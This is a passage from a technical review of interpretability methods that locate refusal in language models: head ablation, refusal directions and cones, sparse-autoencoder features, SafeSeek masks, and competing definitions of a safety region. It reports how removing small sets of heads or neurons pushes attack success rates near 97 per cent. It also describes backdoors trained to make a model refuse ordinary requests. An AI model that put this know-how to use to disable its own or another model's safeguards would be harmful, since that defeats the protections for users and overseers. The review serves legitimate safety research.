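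But Ships counts any change in the output, whether or not it makes refusal less likely. Suppose the intact model refuses, giving the opening word "I" a probability of 0.9, and "Sorry" and "Sure" 0.05 each. If an ablation swaps the probabilities of "I" and "Sorry", the model still refuses, but it gets the same score, 2.46, as an ablation that swaps "I" and "Sure" and makes the model comply. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that any departure from the usual wording suggests compliance, which is plausible but an assumption.

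They ablate heads in two ways. The first, which I will call flattening, shrinks the head's query or key matrix almost to zero, so that the head attends equally to every token available to it and writes a plain average over those tokens to the residual stream. The second, which I will call silencing, shrinks the value matrix, so that the head writes almost nothing.

Flattening the top-scoring head for each query raised the average attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-chat on three sets of harmful queries from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7B, another model built on Llama-2-7B, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55. Zhou and colleagues report that this changes 0.006 per cent of the model's parameters, compared with about 5 per cent for ActSVD or for the neurons of Chen and colleagues. The 0.006 per cent counts only the one matrix they altered, and a small edit can have a large effect if many later layers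 use the head's output.

#### From one query to a dataset, and from one head to a group

Ships scores heads for each query, so the top head can differ between queries. To find heads that matter across a dataset, Zhou and colleagues collect the final layer's activations for all the harmful queries and use a singular value decomposition to extract their main patterns. They repeat this with a head ablated and add up the angles between the two sets of patterns. The sum is the head's score, which is zero if ablating the head leaves the patterns unchanged.

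Their search for groups, called *Sahara*, is greedy. It picks the head with the largest score, keeps that head ablated, and then finds the head that adds most to the change. Choosing five heads in Llama-2-7B this way takes about 5,100 tests, while testing every possible group of five would take about nine trillion. However, Sahara can miss heads that have little effect alone but a large effect together. The ASR was highest with groups of about three heads. With larger groups, the models began to produce nonsense, which the researchers did not count as successful attacks.

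#### Flattening and silencing disagree

In Llama-2-7B-chat, flattening the groups of attention heads chosen for a whole dataset raised the attack success rate by an average of 0.68 on one test set and 0.63 on another. When Zhou and colleagues used silencing both to select and to ablate heads, the increases were 0.02 and zero. The ten highest-scoring heads under flattening hardly overlapped with the ten under silencing.

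Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter because they pick out harmful content, which a head that attends equally to everything cannot do. They suggest that silencing does little because the rest of the model can compensate. But a flattened head also outputs a vector that it would rarely produce in normal use, and that vector may disrupt later layers. Flattening a head could then do a lot of damage even if the head is not normally very important. The damage would have to be fairly specific to refusal, because flattening did little harm on five ordinary benchmarks. Silencing the heads selected by flattening would help to separate these explanations.

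### Scoring by what a head writes

Ablation measures a head's total effect, including everything later layers do with its output. *Projection* measures only what the head itself writes. If $o$ is the vector that a head adds to the residual stream and $r$ is the refusal direction, the score is

$$s=\frac{o\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

In a residual stream with only two dimensions and a refusal direction of (1, 0), a head that writes (3, 4) scores 3, one that writes (0, 5) scores 0, and one that writes (−3, 0) scores −3.

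*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks heads by the absolute value of this score at the last token of the prompt. The first and third heads in the example would therefore tie, although the third pushes against refusal. The same few heads in layers 12 and 16 of Llama-2-7B-chat ranked near the top for all 50 harmful prompts. Masking a moderate number of the top-ranked heads substantially increased the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful. This result led Huang and colleagues to develop training that spreads safety over more heads.

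With more than 100 heads masked, Qwen-7B-Chat, another model tested, increasingly replied with an apology and said it did not understand the question. With 200 heads masked, 46 per cent of its replies were of this kind. Keyword matching would count these confused replies as refusals, wrongly suggesting that safety had recovered.

Zhou and colleagues found that the most important head in Llama-2-7B-chat was in layer 2, far from the heads that Huang and colleagues selected. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a head in layer 2 can supply information to thirty later layers without writing anything along the refusal direction. Ablation can detect such a head, but projection will usually miss it.

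### Detecting harm and producing refusal

Chu and colleagues score two kinds of head separately. They use 51 pairs of prompts that differ by a word or so, such as a request to make a "bomb" and the same request with "model" instead. For *detection heads*, they measure how much more the last token attends to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. A head that gives "bomb" a weight of 0.30 and "model" a weight of 0.05 scores 0.25 on that pair.

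For *refusal heads*, they use projection and keep the sign. Their refusal direction $d_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ is the average residual stream while the model replies to the harmful prompts, minus the average while it replies to the harmless ones. If $o(y)$ is a head's average output during reply $y$, its score is

$$c=\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\big[\,o(y)\cdot d_\ell\,\big]$$

where the average runs over replies to harmful prompts. They score *safety neurons*, which here are single MLP activations, in the same way.

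Since the direction comes from replies, it reflects every difference between a typical refusal and a typical set of instructions, including tone and format. The formula also doesn't scale $d_\ell$ to a standard length. Differences in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, so ranking heads from all layers together probably favours late ones. This could partly explain why Chu and colleagues find refusal heads mainly in late layers and detection heads in early and middle ones.

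#### Testing the link between them

Chu and colleagues tested whether detection heads drive refusal heads in six models. Ablating up to 5 per cent of all heads, starting with the strongest detection heads, sharply reduced what the refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction. Ablating up to 3 per cent of MLP neurons, starting with the strongest safety neurons, reduced it even more. Ablating random heads or neurons had little effect, but these were not matched by layer to the targeted ones, so many would have come after some of the refusal heads and could not have influenced those heads.

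Their patching test provides stronger evidence. They copied only the detection heads' output between matching harmless and harmful runs. In five models, copying the harmless output into the harmful run closed 20 to 35 per cent of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, while copying the harmful output into the harmless run closed 39 to 71 per cent. Patching the detection heads was therefore better at starting the refusal signal than at stopping it, as one would expect if other parts of the model also detect harm. In Llama 3, the figures were only 0.7 and 18 per cent, so refusal in that model seems to depend on other routes.

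The detection heads also responded to more than alarming vocabulary. In the three models that Chu and colleagues checked, their signal was about three to four times stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless prompts written to look harmful. The signal was even weaker for hard mathematics problems, so difficulty does not explain it. The refusal heads were less selective. In Llama 2, their signal was about the same for ordinary harmless prompts and harmless prompts that looked harmful.

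#### Attention and MLPs in 18 pairs of models

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for a similar difference in function between whole attention and MLP modules. They studied 18 pretrained models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each paired with its version after instruction and safety training.

To measure detection, they trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts using what each module added to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they compared the logits $z$ of refusal words, $\mathcal{R}$, and compliance words, $\mathcal{C}$, much as Liu and colleagues did, but computed them from the residual stream $h$ at every layer:

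$$\mathrm{RES}(h)=\log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}e^{z_r(h)}-\log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}e^{z_c(h)}$$

A module's refusal writing is how much this number changes when the module's output is added. If an MLP raises the number by 2 on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones, the harm-selective part is the difference, 1.5.

Probes on attention outputs separated the prompts better, averaged over layers, than probes on MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. Harm-selective refusal writing was stronger in the MLPs than in attention in all 18 trained models, and came mostly from late layers. The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23 per cent of the MLPs' positive writing before training and 64 per cent after. Training did not consistently make harmfulness easier to detect.

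The measure may partly explain why refusal writing appears late. Early layers may store information in a form that the final matrix cannot decode, so the measure could miss refusal writing there. Weng and colleagues do have causal evidence for the link between the two modules. Changing early attention outputs shifted the final refusal measure, and restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift. Restoring later attention outputs removed substantially less.

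The strength of the MLPs doesn't rule out the refusal heads of Chu and colleagues. Weng and colleagues add up the contributions of all the heads in a layer, so heads that write against refusal can cancel one that writes towards it. Across layers, attention's negative contributions were larger than its positive ones, even after training.

Stronger MLP writing also doesn't mean that training changed the MLP weights, because an MLP's output can change when its input does. Liu and colleagues found that the detectable changes in Qwen2.5-7B were all in attention. However, when Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention weights in Llama 2's chat model with those of the pretrained model, it remained almost as safe. The changes that matter most in Llama 2 are therefore probably outside attention. The two results may differ simply because the models were trained differently.

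### What one direction can miss

Projection depends on having the right refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, the head that writes (0, 5) scores zero, but it may be one of the most important heads in the model if the direction (0, 1) also makes the model refuse.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that several directions can control refusal. They searched for these directions using gradient descent instead of subtracting average activations. Adding more of a direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop refusals of harmful prompts without changing replies to harmless ones.

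They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Starting from perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$, they considered every combination with no negative coefficients:

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

These combinations form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The evidence is stronger for two or three dimensions than for five, because the weakest directions in a cone had much less effect as dimensions were added, particularly in small models.

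#### Perpendicular directions are not independent

Removing one direction from a vector leaves its component along a perpendicular direction unchanged. In a transformer this holds only at the layer where the removal takes place, because later layers compute new outputs from the altered vector. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one, but removing either weakened the other in later layers.

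They therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions pass if removing either one doesn't change how strongly the activations point along the other, at any layer considered. Several refusal directions approximately passed, although each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together reduced refusals more than removing the usual direction did. This is fairly good evidence that refusal in this model involves more than one mechanism.

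Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated with the usual refusal direction, so their search may have missed mechanisms that produce different replies. Gradient descent can also find directions that affect refusal when researchers manipulate them but that the model seldom uses. As a partial check, the team showed that changing the prompt alone could suppress one of the independent directions.

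Chu et al. and Huang et al. both score each head along only one direction at a time. Their lists of heads may be accurate for the direction they chose but omit heads that support refusal in another way.

### Learned features as candidates

The learned features of a sparse autoencoder offer another set of candidates. The autoencoder computes feature activations $z$ from a residual vector $h$ and uses them to rebuild the vector:

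$$z=f(W_{enc}\,h),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}\,z$$

Each feature has its own vector in $W_{dec}$, so researchers can compare that vector with the refusal direction. They can also ablate a set of features by setting their entries in $z$ to zero before rebuilding $h$, as *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes. The rebuilt vector always differs slightly from the original, which adds some error to any ablation test.

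*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an autoencoder with 32,768 features, 50 of them active at a time, to decompose a small model's refusal direction. The direction consisted mostly of features for tone, such as hedging, official language, polite phrasing and apology. Only one feature produced the opening word responsible for the causal effect. A head could therefore score highly on projection onto this direction because it makes the reply sound formal.

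To choose candidates from so many features, Joad and colleagues compare how often each feature is active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered. The score is the difference between the two rates, so a feature active on 80 per cent of the refused prompts and 10 per cent of the answered ones scores 0.7. They leave out prompts on which the model made a mistake, such as harmful requests that it answered.

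In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) select features in two steps. In each layer, they keep the ten features whose vectors are most similar to the refusal direction. They then rank these by *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of patching a feature by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the output. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the features. The final selection has 20 features.

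In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, combining similarity with attribution patching found features with more influence on refusal than attribution patching alone, which often selected irrelevant features because it uses only the first word of the reply. Similarity alone worked in Llama but not in Gemma. Yeo and colleagues judged replies with a classifier from HarmBench because Llama Guard often gave incoherent text a low risk score.

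Yeo and colleagues also ran the selection on seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Changing these shared features affected refusal more than changing the features specific to a category, even within that category. They therefore call the shared ones refusal features and the others harm features.

Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models. Suppressing 100 times as many randomly chosen features reduced it by 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama. This supports the order that Chu and colleagues and Weng and colleagues propose, in which harm detection comes before refusal. The feature labels are less certain, since this rule would count any feature that responds to all the prompts as a refusal feature, for example one that responds because they all ask for instructions.

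The selection also has the same limits as projection. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the quality of the refusal direction, and that selecting 20 features may leave out relevant ones. The first step would exclude a feature that acts along a second refusal direction, however large its effect.

### SafeSeek: a mask on every unit

*SafeSeek*, by Yu and colleagues, learns which components to keep in order to find a *circuit*, a set of components that together carry out a behaviour. It needs no refusal direction and doesn't score components one at a time. The components can be weights, neurons, heads or layers. For refusal, Yu and colleagues used whole attention heads and single MLP neurons as the components, where a neuron is one output of a weight matrix.

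Every unit $u$ gets an adjustable number $z_u$, which a sigmoid function turns into a mask between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the unit's output by its mask. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training changes only the masks, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(y\mid x;G)\,\|\,p(y\mid x;G_m)\big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_u m_u,\qquad m_u=\mathrm{sigmoid}(z_u)$$

Here $G$ is the full model and $G_m$ is the masked one. The first term is the *faithfulness loss*, which is small when the masked model gives nearly the same output as the full one. The second is the *sparsity loss*, which adds $\lambda$ for each unit kept. Roughly, a unit is kept if removing it would increase the faithfulness loss by more than $\lambda$.

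#### Making the masks all or nothing

A mask of 0.3 only partly removes a unit. If researchers rounded the masks only after training, the resulting circuit could behave quite differently from the model they had trained. If they rounded during training, a tiny change in $z_u$ would usually leave the rounded mask unchanged, so the gradient would be zero and training couldn't proceed.

The *straight-through estimator* gets around this by using the rounded mask $\hat m_u$ when the model runs and the smooth mask when it computes gradients:

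$$m_u^{ste}=m_u+\mathrm{sg}(\hat m_u-m_u)$$

The function $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Yu and colleagues start every $z_u$ at 0.2, which gives a smooth mask of 0.55 and a rounded mask of 1, so the model is intact at first. If training lowers $z_u$ to −0.1, the smooth mask falls to 0.475, which rounds to 0, and the unit switches off. The gradient still reaches $z_u$ through the smooth mask, so the unit can switch on again.

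Without the estimator, removing the circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the attack success rate to only 21 per cent. Accuracy on school mathematics fell to 42 per cent, compared with 68 per cent with the estimator.

#### Keeping the circuit and removing it

For refusal, SafeSeek trains two masks at once. One defines a small circuit that should refuse harmful prompts by itself. The other defines a large remainder that should keep the model's general abilities but no longer refuse. Training also penalizes units that belong to both. It used 100 examples and took about half an hour.

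Yu and colleagues then tested both parts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were as follows, where AgentHarm is a set of harmful tasks for AI agents that played no part in training the masks:

| Test | Heads | MLP neurons | ASR, familiar prompt source (%) | ASR, AgentHarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | All | All | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| Only the circuit kept | 0.32% kept | 1.38% kept | 0.0 | 0.0 |
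| Circuit removed | 3.03% removed | 0.79% removed | 96.9 | 81.5 |

Yu and colleagues report that the model kept 92.1 per cent of its general capability after the removal. This matches the share it kept of its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, which fell from 69.7 to 64.2. Guessing would score 25, so the model kept about 88 per cent of its advantage over guessing. It lost proportionally less on the other two benchmarks. In Qwen3-8B, removal raised the attack success rate from 0.3 to 99.2 per cent and lowered the MMLU score by only 2.2 points.

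The removal result is strong evidence that refusal depends on something in the removed set. The size of the effect and the modest loss of ability make general damage an unlikely explanation, though Yu and colleagues do not report a control with a random mask of the same size. The result for the kept circuit is harder to interpret. A model would also get an ASR of zero if it refused everything or produced harmless nonsense, and a model with nearly all its heads and neurons switched off might well do either.

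The kept and removed sets are also different circuits. The removed set has about 31 heads and the kept set about 3, so at least 28 of the removed heads were unnecessary for the kept set's result. The kept set has more neurons than the removed set.

Yu and colleagues ran a more complete test on backdoors that they had trained into models. In one, a trigger phrase made Llama 3.1 refuse ordinary requests. Removing 0.42 per cent of the neurons cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to zero on familiar data and 0.4 per cent on new data. The model's replies to prompts with the trigger also matched the reference answers about as closely as they had before the backdoor was added. There is no comparable record of how a model should behave without its refusal circuit.

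#### Why the circuit need not be the only one

A hypothetical model has four heads that each add 1 to a refusal signal, and it refuses when the total is at least 3. Removing any two heads stops the refusals, so a search for the smallest set to remove could return any of six pairs. Keeping any three heads preserves the refusals, so there are four equally small circuits. An optimiser will report one set to remove and one circuit to keep, and which ones it finds may depend on the starting values or the order of the training examples. The removed set and the circuit will differ in size, as they did in Llama 3.1.

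The four heads in this model do the same job, and three are enough, so switching them off one at a time would find nothing. A mask has the advantage that it can find their joint effect, but it doesn't show that they all do the same job. SafeSeek sets roughly a million masks in Llama 3.1 using only 100 examples, so there could be a great many solutions. Its high attack success rate (ASR) on AgentHarm shows that the solution it found works on new prompts, but not whether others would work equally well.

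Yu and colleagues' results suggest that removing a different set of components can also stop refusals. Masking only neurons, 0.32 per cent of those in attention and the MLP, raised the attack success rate to 96.1 per cent and gave the same MMLU score as masking the mixed set of heads and neurons. This matters to a developer who wants to protect refusals by freezing a circuit. In the four-head model, freezing two heads would leave the other two free to change, and losing those would also stop the refusals.

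## How the definitions of a safety region differ

If removing either of two sets of components can stop a model from refusing, "safety region" is ambiguous without a rule for choosing between them. The published rules differ in which components they cover, what they measure and how they treat harmless prompts. Researchers also make different claims about the regions they find.

### Necessary, sufficient and specific

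Ablating a region tests whether it is *necessary* for refusal, while patching it or keeping only that region tests whether it is *sufficient*. A region is *specific* if the same intervention on a random selection of the same size, preferably layer-matched, does not have the same effect.

A region can be necessary or sufficient simply because it is large, as the whole model is. If we add a thousand irrelevant neurons to a necessary region, the larger region is also necessary, so we can't infer from a region's necessity that any particular neuron in it is relevant.

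Researchers don't always use "necessary" and "sufficient" this way. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared scoring methods by setting rows of weight matrices to zero. They call a set of rows sufficient if zeroing it produces the intended effect, which in their experiments was to make a model refuse. By that definition, the neurons that Yiran Zhao and colleagues identified would be sufficient, because zeroing them was enough to end most refusals. In the usual sense, the same result is evidence that the neurons are necessary.

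Papers also differ in what they mean by "specific". Eswar and colleagues mean that a layer-matched random control does not reproduce the effect. Yiran Zhao and colleagues call their neurons specific to safety because the model kept its general abilities without them. Neurons essential for all language would meet the first definition but have no special connection with safety.

Eswar and colleagues do not claim that their rows are necessary or unique. They argue that pruning and safety editing require only sufficiency and specificity, but that anyone who presents the top-ranked rows as the mechanism of refusal must also show necessity.

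### The definitions side by side

In the last column, "specific" means that a random selection of similar size had little effect.

| Method | Unit selected | Quantity scored | Combined across prompts | Harmless prompts subtracted | Second model needed | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | Weight × slope of refusal loss | Mean of absolute values | Yes, as a set | No | Necessary |
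| Wanda | Weight | Weight × size of its input | Root of summed squares | No | No | Necessary |
| ESI | Weight | Slope of judged safety × spread of weights | Mean slope, then absolute value | No | A judge | Necessary, specific |
| NLSR | Entry of a LoRA matrix | Size after extrapolation and rank reduction | Pooled | No | A less safe version | Sufficient for repair |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column, attention or MLP | Change in output on removal | Must pass on every prompt | No | No | Necessary, specific |
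| Change score | MLP activation | Change after safety training | Root mean square | No | A version without safety training | Sufficient, specific |
| TripWire | Row of gate or up matrix | How well activity separates harmful from ordinary prompts | Ranking of all prompts | Yes, as a filter | No | Sufficient |
| Perturbation probing | MLP activation | Push towards refusal words × change in activity | Root mean square | No | No | Necessary, sufficient, specific |
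| Ships | Attention head | Change in output on ablation | Separate for each prompt, or pooled | No | No | Necessary |
| Safety layers | Run of layers | Refusals after scaling | Count | Compared in stage one | No | Necessary |
| SafeSeek | Any; heads and neurons for refusal | Learned mask | Mean loss | Indirectly, in training | No | Necessary and sufficient, for two different sets |

The random controls for the change score and perturbation probing were stricter than those for SafeNeuron and ESI. They either had the same number of components in each layer as the real selection or came from the same layers, while the controls for SafeNeuron and ESI came from anywhere in the model.

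Fewer people can use a method that requires a second model. Someone with only a released chat model can't compute the change score, and using the pretrained version as the second model would mix the effects of safety training with those of all other training. Qi and colleagues raise this objection to methods that compare models with and without safety training. ESI requires only a judge in addition to the model being studied.

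Small differences in how scores are combined across prompts can also matter. A weight with opposite effects on different prompts can score highly under SNIP, which takes absolute values before averaging, but those effects cancel under ESI, which averages first.

### Four rules applied to the same scores

The choice of rule can change the region even when every score stays the same. Suppose a model has five neurons, and a method gives them these scores on three harmful prompts and on a set of harmless ones:

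| Neuron | Harmful prompt 1 | Harmful prompt 2 | Harmful prompt 3 | Harmful mean | Harmless | Mean minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 0.0 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 8 | 5.7 | 1 | 4.7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.0 |

Each of these rules resembles one that researchers have used:

| Rule | Region |
|---|---|
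| Top two by harmful mean | A and B |
| Above 4 on every harmful prompt | A and C |
| Top two by harmful mean, minus the top harmless neuron | B |
| Top two by harmful mean minus harmless score | B and C |

No neuron is in all four regions, so their IoU is zero. SNIP without subtraction works roughly like the first rule in the table, and SafeNeuron uses the "every prompt" rule. Wei and colleagues subtracted one set from another, as in the third row. TripWire compares harmful and harmless prompts, like the last rule, but measures the contrast differently.

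The definitions differ mainly on neuron A, which is very active on everything. A developer who wants to change how a model refuses without side effects should leave A alone. A developer who wants to protect refusals during fine-tuning might need to freeze it, because training on ordinary data will probably change a neuron that is active on ordinary text. Yiran Zhao and colleagues suggest that this kind of overlap between the safety and utility regions is why harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety. Subtracting the utility region is therefore better suited to changing refusals than to protecting them.

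Neuron D has the highest score in the table but is in none of the regions. It ranks third by root mean square (5.8, against 5.0 for C) but fourth by the ordinary mean. If prompt 1 represents a rare and dangerous kind of request, leaving D out could be a serious mistake.

### Three criteria for a safety region

Zongmin Li and colleagues propose three criteria, which they adapted from research on editing the facts a model has learned:

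- *Reliability*: changing or constraining the region should produce a corresponding change in how the model responds to safety-related questions.
- *Locality*: doing so should leave the model's other abilities unaffected.
- *Convergent identifiability*: a method should find the same region whichever safety dataset it uses, even if the datasets cover different kinds of harm.

The researchers list several tests of reliability, including ablation, scaling and freezing during harmful fine-tuning, and these need not agree. Ablation changes only the region, while freezing lets everything except the region change. A region could easily pass the ablation test and fail the freezing test if fine-tuning can make the model comply with harmful requests by changing other parts of it.

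Locality is a matter of degree, and perfect locality may be impossible. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) examined directions in weight and activation space instead of sets of components, and found no subspace that served safety alone. Directions that strongly affected behaviour amplified both useful and harmful responses, and useful and harmful prompts activated overlapping parts of activation space. A few neurons could still serve only safety, but these results are a reason to doubt that all of a model's safety behaviour could be separated from its other abilities.

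According to Zongmin Li and colleagues, most earlier work had tested reliability and locality to some extent, but nobody had tested convergent identifiability. Wei and colleagues drew several samples of prompts but did not check whether each sample led to the same region.

### Whether the region must be the same for every dataset

The five neurons show why it is a problem if the region changes with the prompt. Selecting the top two neurons using only prompt 1 gives A and D, prompt 2 gives A and C, and prompt 3 gives A and B. The three regions have an IoU of 0.25 because they contain four different neurons in total and share only A. If A is then subtracted as a utility neuron, the regions share no neurons.

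A developer who used only prompt 2 would then freeze C and leave B and D free to change, even if those neurons are needed to refuse requests like prompts 1 and 3. Nobody knows in advance every harmful request that a model will receive, so a region that works only for the prompts used to find it has limited value. Zongmin Li and colleagues also argue that if a safety region is a property of the model's parameters, the choice of prompts shouldn't alter it, and the ideal IoU is exactly 1.

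#### Regions that differ for good reasons

A model might use partly different neurons for different kinds of harm. Liu and colleagues ran perturbation probing on prompts about suicide and compared the 50 neurons it selected with the 50 it selected for general harmful prompts. The two sets overlapped by 66 per cent, and the most important general neuron ranked below 500th for suicide. When they switched off the general neurons, the model's responses to 7 of 17 suicide prompts changed from unclear to refusals. This small test suggests that at least some of the difference between the two regions was real, and that a method returning the same 50 neurons for both datasets would have missed it.

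Different regions can also do the same job. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied small networks in which researchers could check every candidate explanation. For a network that computes XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on), it listed 56 logical formulas of a given depth, four of which could be mapped onto the network. The paper also notes that researchers who study circuits routinely write about "the circuit" for a task without stating their assumption that there is only one.

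Larger models also seem to sometimes have more than one set of neurons that is sufficient for the same answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative sufficient subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If refusal works similarly, a model may have fewer alternative safety regions for blatantly harmful requests than for borderline ones.

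In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined whether different circuits carry out different computations. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and must continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, and even repeated searches with equally common tokens gave different circuits. But connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

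As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules that did rely on different components, and their tests detected the difference. Copying is much simpler than deciding whether to refuse, so the result may not carry over to safety. But it means that a low IoU alone is weak evidence that two regions work differently.

A high IoU is also weak evidence that a method has found the right region. Ranking weights only by size would give an IoU of 1 whatever datasets were used, because the ranking ignores the prompts. Eswar and colleagues found that some of the scores with the most stable rankings were among the worst at identifying components that mattered.

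#### Testing transfer instead of identity

For most practical purposes, whether a region found with one dataset also affects refusals on another matters more than whether both datasets identify the same region. Researchers can test for this transfer by switching the region off and measuring refusals on the second dataset, as several ablation studies, including that of Liu and colleagues, already do in some form. A region that passes this test is useful for editing or monitoring a model even if another region would work equally well. Passing is not enough for freezing, which has to protect every region whose loss would end refusals.

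Convergent identifiability matters for the stronger claim that a model has one safety region and that a method has found it. If different prompts produce different regions, either the claim is false or the method is not good enough to establish it. Zongmin Li and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They suggest that safety mechanisms could be spread out and vary with the input, that a region might have no precise boundary, or that other neurons might take over when someone freezes the selected ones. They describe their study as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, and do not deny that the methods can be effective in particular settings.

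### Where the methods place safety

The methods also disagree about where in a model the important parts are.

| Method | Parts searched | Models | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNeuron | Attention and MLP | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 77% in attention; switching off those in the first 10 of 32 layers was enough |
| ESI | All weights | Ordinary (dense) models | Value matrices and MLPs in middle layers |
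| ESI | All weights | Mixture-of-experts models | MLP experts in late layers |
| TripWire | MLP gate and up matrices | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Peak in layers 12–16 of 32 |
| TripWire | MLP gate and up matrices | Qwen2.5-7B | Mostly layers 15–21 of 28 |
| Perturbation probing | MLP activations | Qwen3-4B | Last seven of 36 layers |

#### Attention or MLP

Much of the disagreement about attention comes from where researchers looked. Wei Zhao and colleagues searched only the MLPs because these hold most of a model's parameters and many researchers regard them as its main store of knowledge. *Who Transfers Safety?* concentrated on attention to study how information moves through the model. Zhou and colleagues studied only attention. None of these searches can show whether attention or the MLPs matter more.

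SafeNeuron searched both attention and MLP neurons, but its figure of 77 per cent in attention may depend on a setting. According to Zongmin Li and colleagues, the released code first takes the top 1,000 neurons from each query, key and value matrix and the top 2,000 from each up and down matrix. On every prompt, 3,000 of the 7,000 candidates in each layer, or 43 per cent, are therefore in attention. If the original experiment used these numbers, the share rose to 77 per cent because attention neurons stayed near the top of their own matrices more consistently than MLP neurons did. That would not mean that they contributed more.

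When Qi and colleagues used the same method as a comparison, they described selecting 200 neurons from attention and 1,200 from the MLP, which would put most of the region in the MLP. The split between attention and MLP is therefore partly the researcher's choice.

#### Early, middle or late layers

Methods locate safety neurons at different depths partly because their scores measure different things. Ablation can give high scores to early neurons whose effects depend on later layers, whereas perturbation probing favours late neurons that directly affect the opening words of a reply. Liu and colleagues applied perturbation probing to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, and for seven of them all the selected neurons were in the last seven layers. Those seven included arithmetic and factual recall, where switching the neurons off had no effect. The late location of the refusal neurons is therefore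 weak evidence of where in the model refusal is determined.

The selected neurons also depend on the word used to represent refusal. When Liu and colleagues changed this word, only 30 per cent of the selected neurons stayed the same. They regard this as expected, since a different word defines a different behaviour.

TripWire measures activity only at the last token of the prompt. It would miss a neuron in an early layer that responds to "bomb" at that word's position, unless the information had already reached the end of the prompt. This could explain why the method finds almost nothing in early layers. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) also found text safety neurons mainly in the middle layers, in the MLP gate matrices of ten models that process both images and text. It found only 48 to 130 per model, while TripWire selects 2,500.

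#### Differences between models

When one method gives different locations in different models, the models are a more likely cause. TripWire's neurons begin to appear in large numbers around layer 8 in the Llama models and around layer 13 in Qwen2.5-7B. ESI's locations also shift in mixture-of-experts models, from attention to MLPs and from middle layers to late ones. The shift to MLPs could be because Qi and colleagues added up the scores of all the weights in each layer, and most of the weights in these models are in the MLP experts. This doesn't explain the shift to late layers.

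The locations vary even within Llama-2-7B-Chat, from an attention head in layer 2 to heads in layers 12 and 16, so differences between models can't fully explain the variation. These results could all be correct if detection comes before refusal, as Chu and colleagues propose.

SafeNeuron and ESI also conflict less than they appear to. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which both teams studied, the 16 layers that Yiran Zhao and colleagues found important include some of the middle layers with the highest ESI scores.

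SafeNeuron and TripWire conflict more directly over the early layers of Llama 2. In SafeNeuron, Yiran Zhao and colleagues find neurons there that they consider specific to safety, while in TripWire, Wei Zhao and colleagues find almost none, at least in the MLP. SafeNeuron has no utility subtraction, so it may have selected early neurons that do general language processing. Applying TripWire's filters to SafeNeuron's early MLP neurons, at every token instead of only the last, would help show whether those neurons are specific to safety.

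## The same method run on different datasets

Two methods that measure different things can place safety in different parts of a model without either being wrong. That explanation doesn't apply when a single method selects different parts as the prompts change. Zongmin Li and colleagues tested whether this happens with four methods, counting SNIP and Wanda as one. They ran each method on ten identification datasets and measured how much the ten resulting regions overlapped. The search for safety layers produced no stable region to compare, so the comparison covers only SNIP, Wanda, SafeNeuron and NLSR.

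### Ten datasets for each method

The first dataset for each method was the one used in its original paper, such as AdvBench for SNIP and Wanda. The researchers drew the other nine from the PKU-SafeRLHF collections and matched them to the original in size and format. Each dataset covered several kinds of harm. The researchers found the utility region by running each method on the harmless Alpaca-Cleaned prompts that Wei and colleagues had used, then subtracted it from all ten safety regions.

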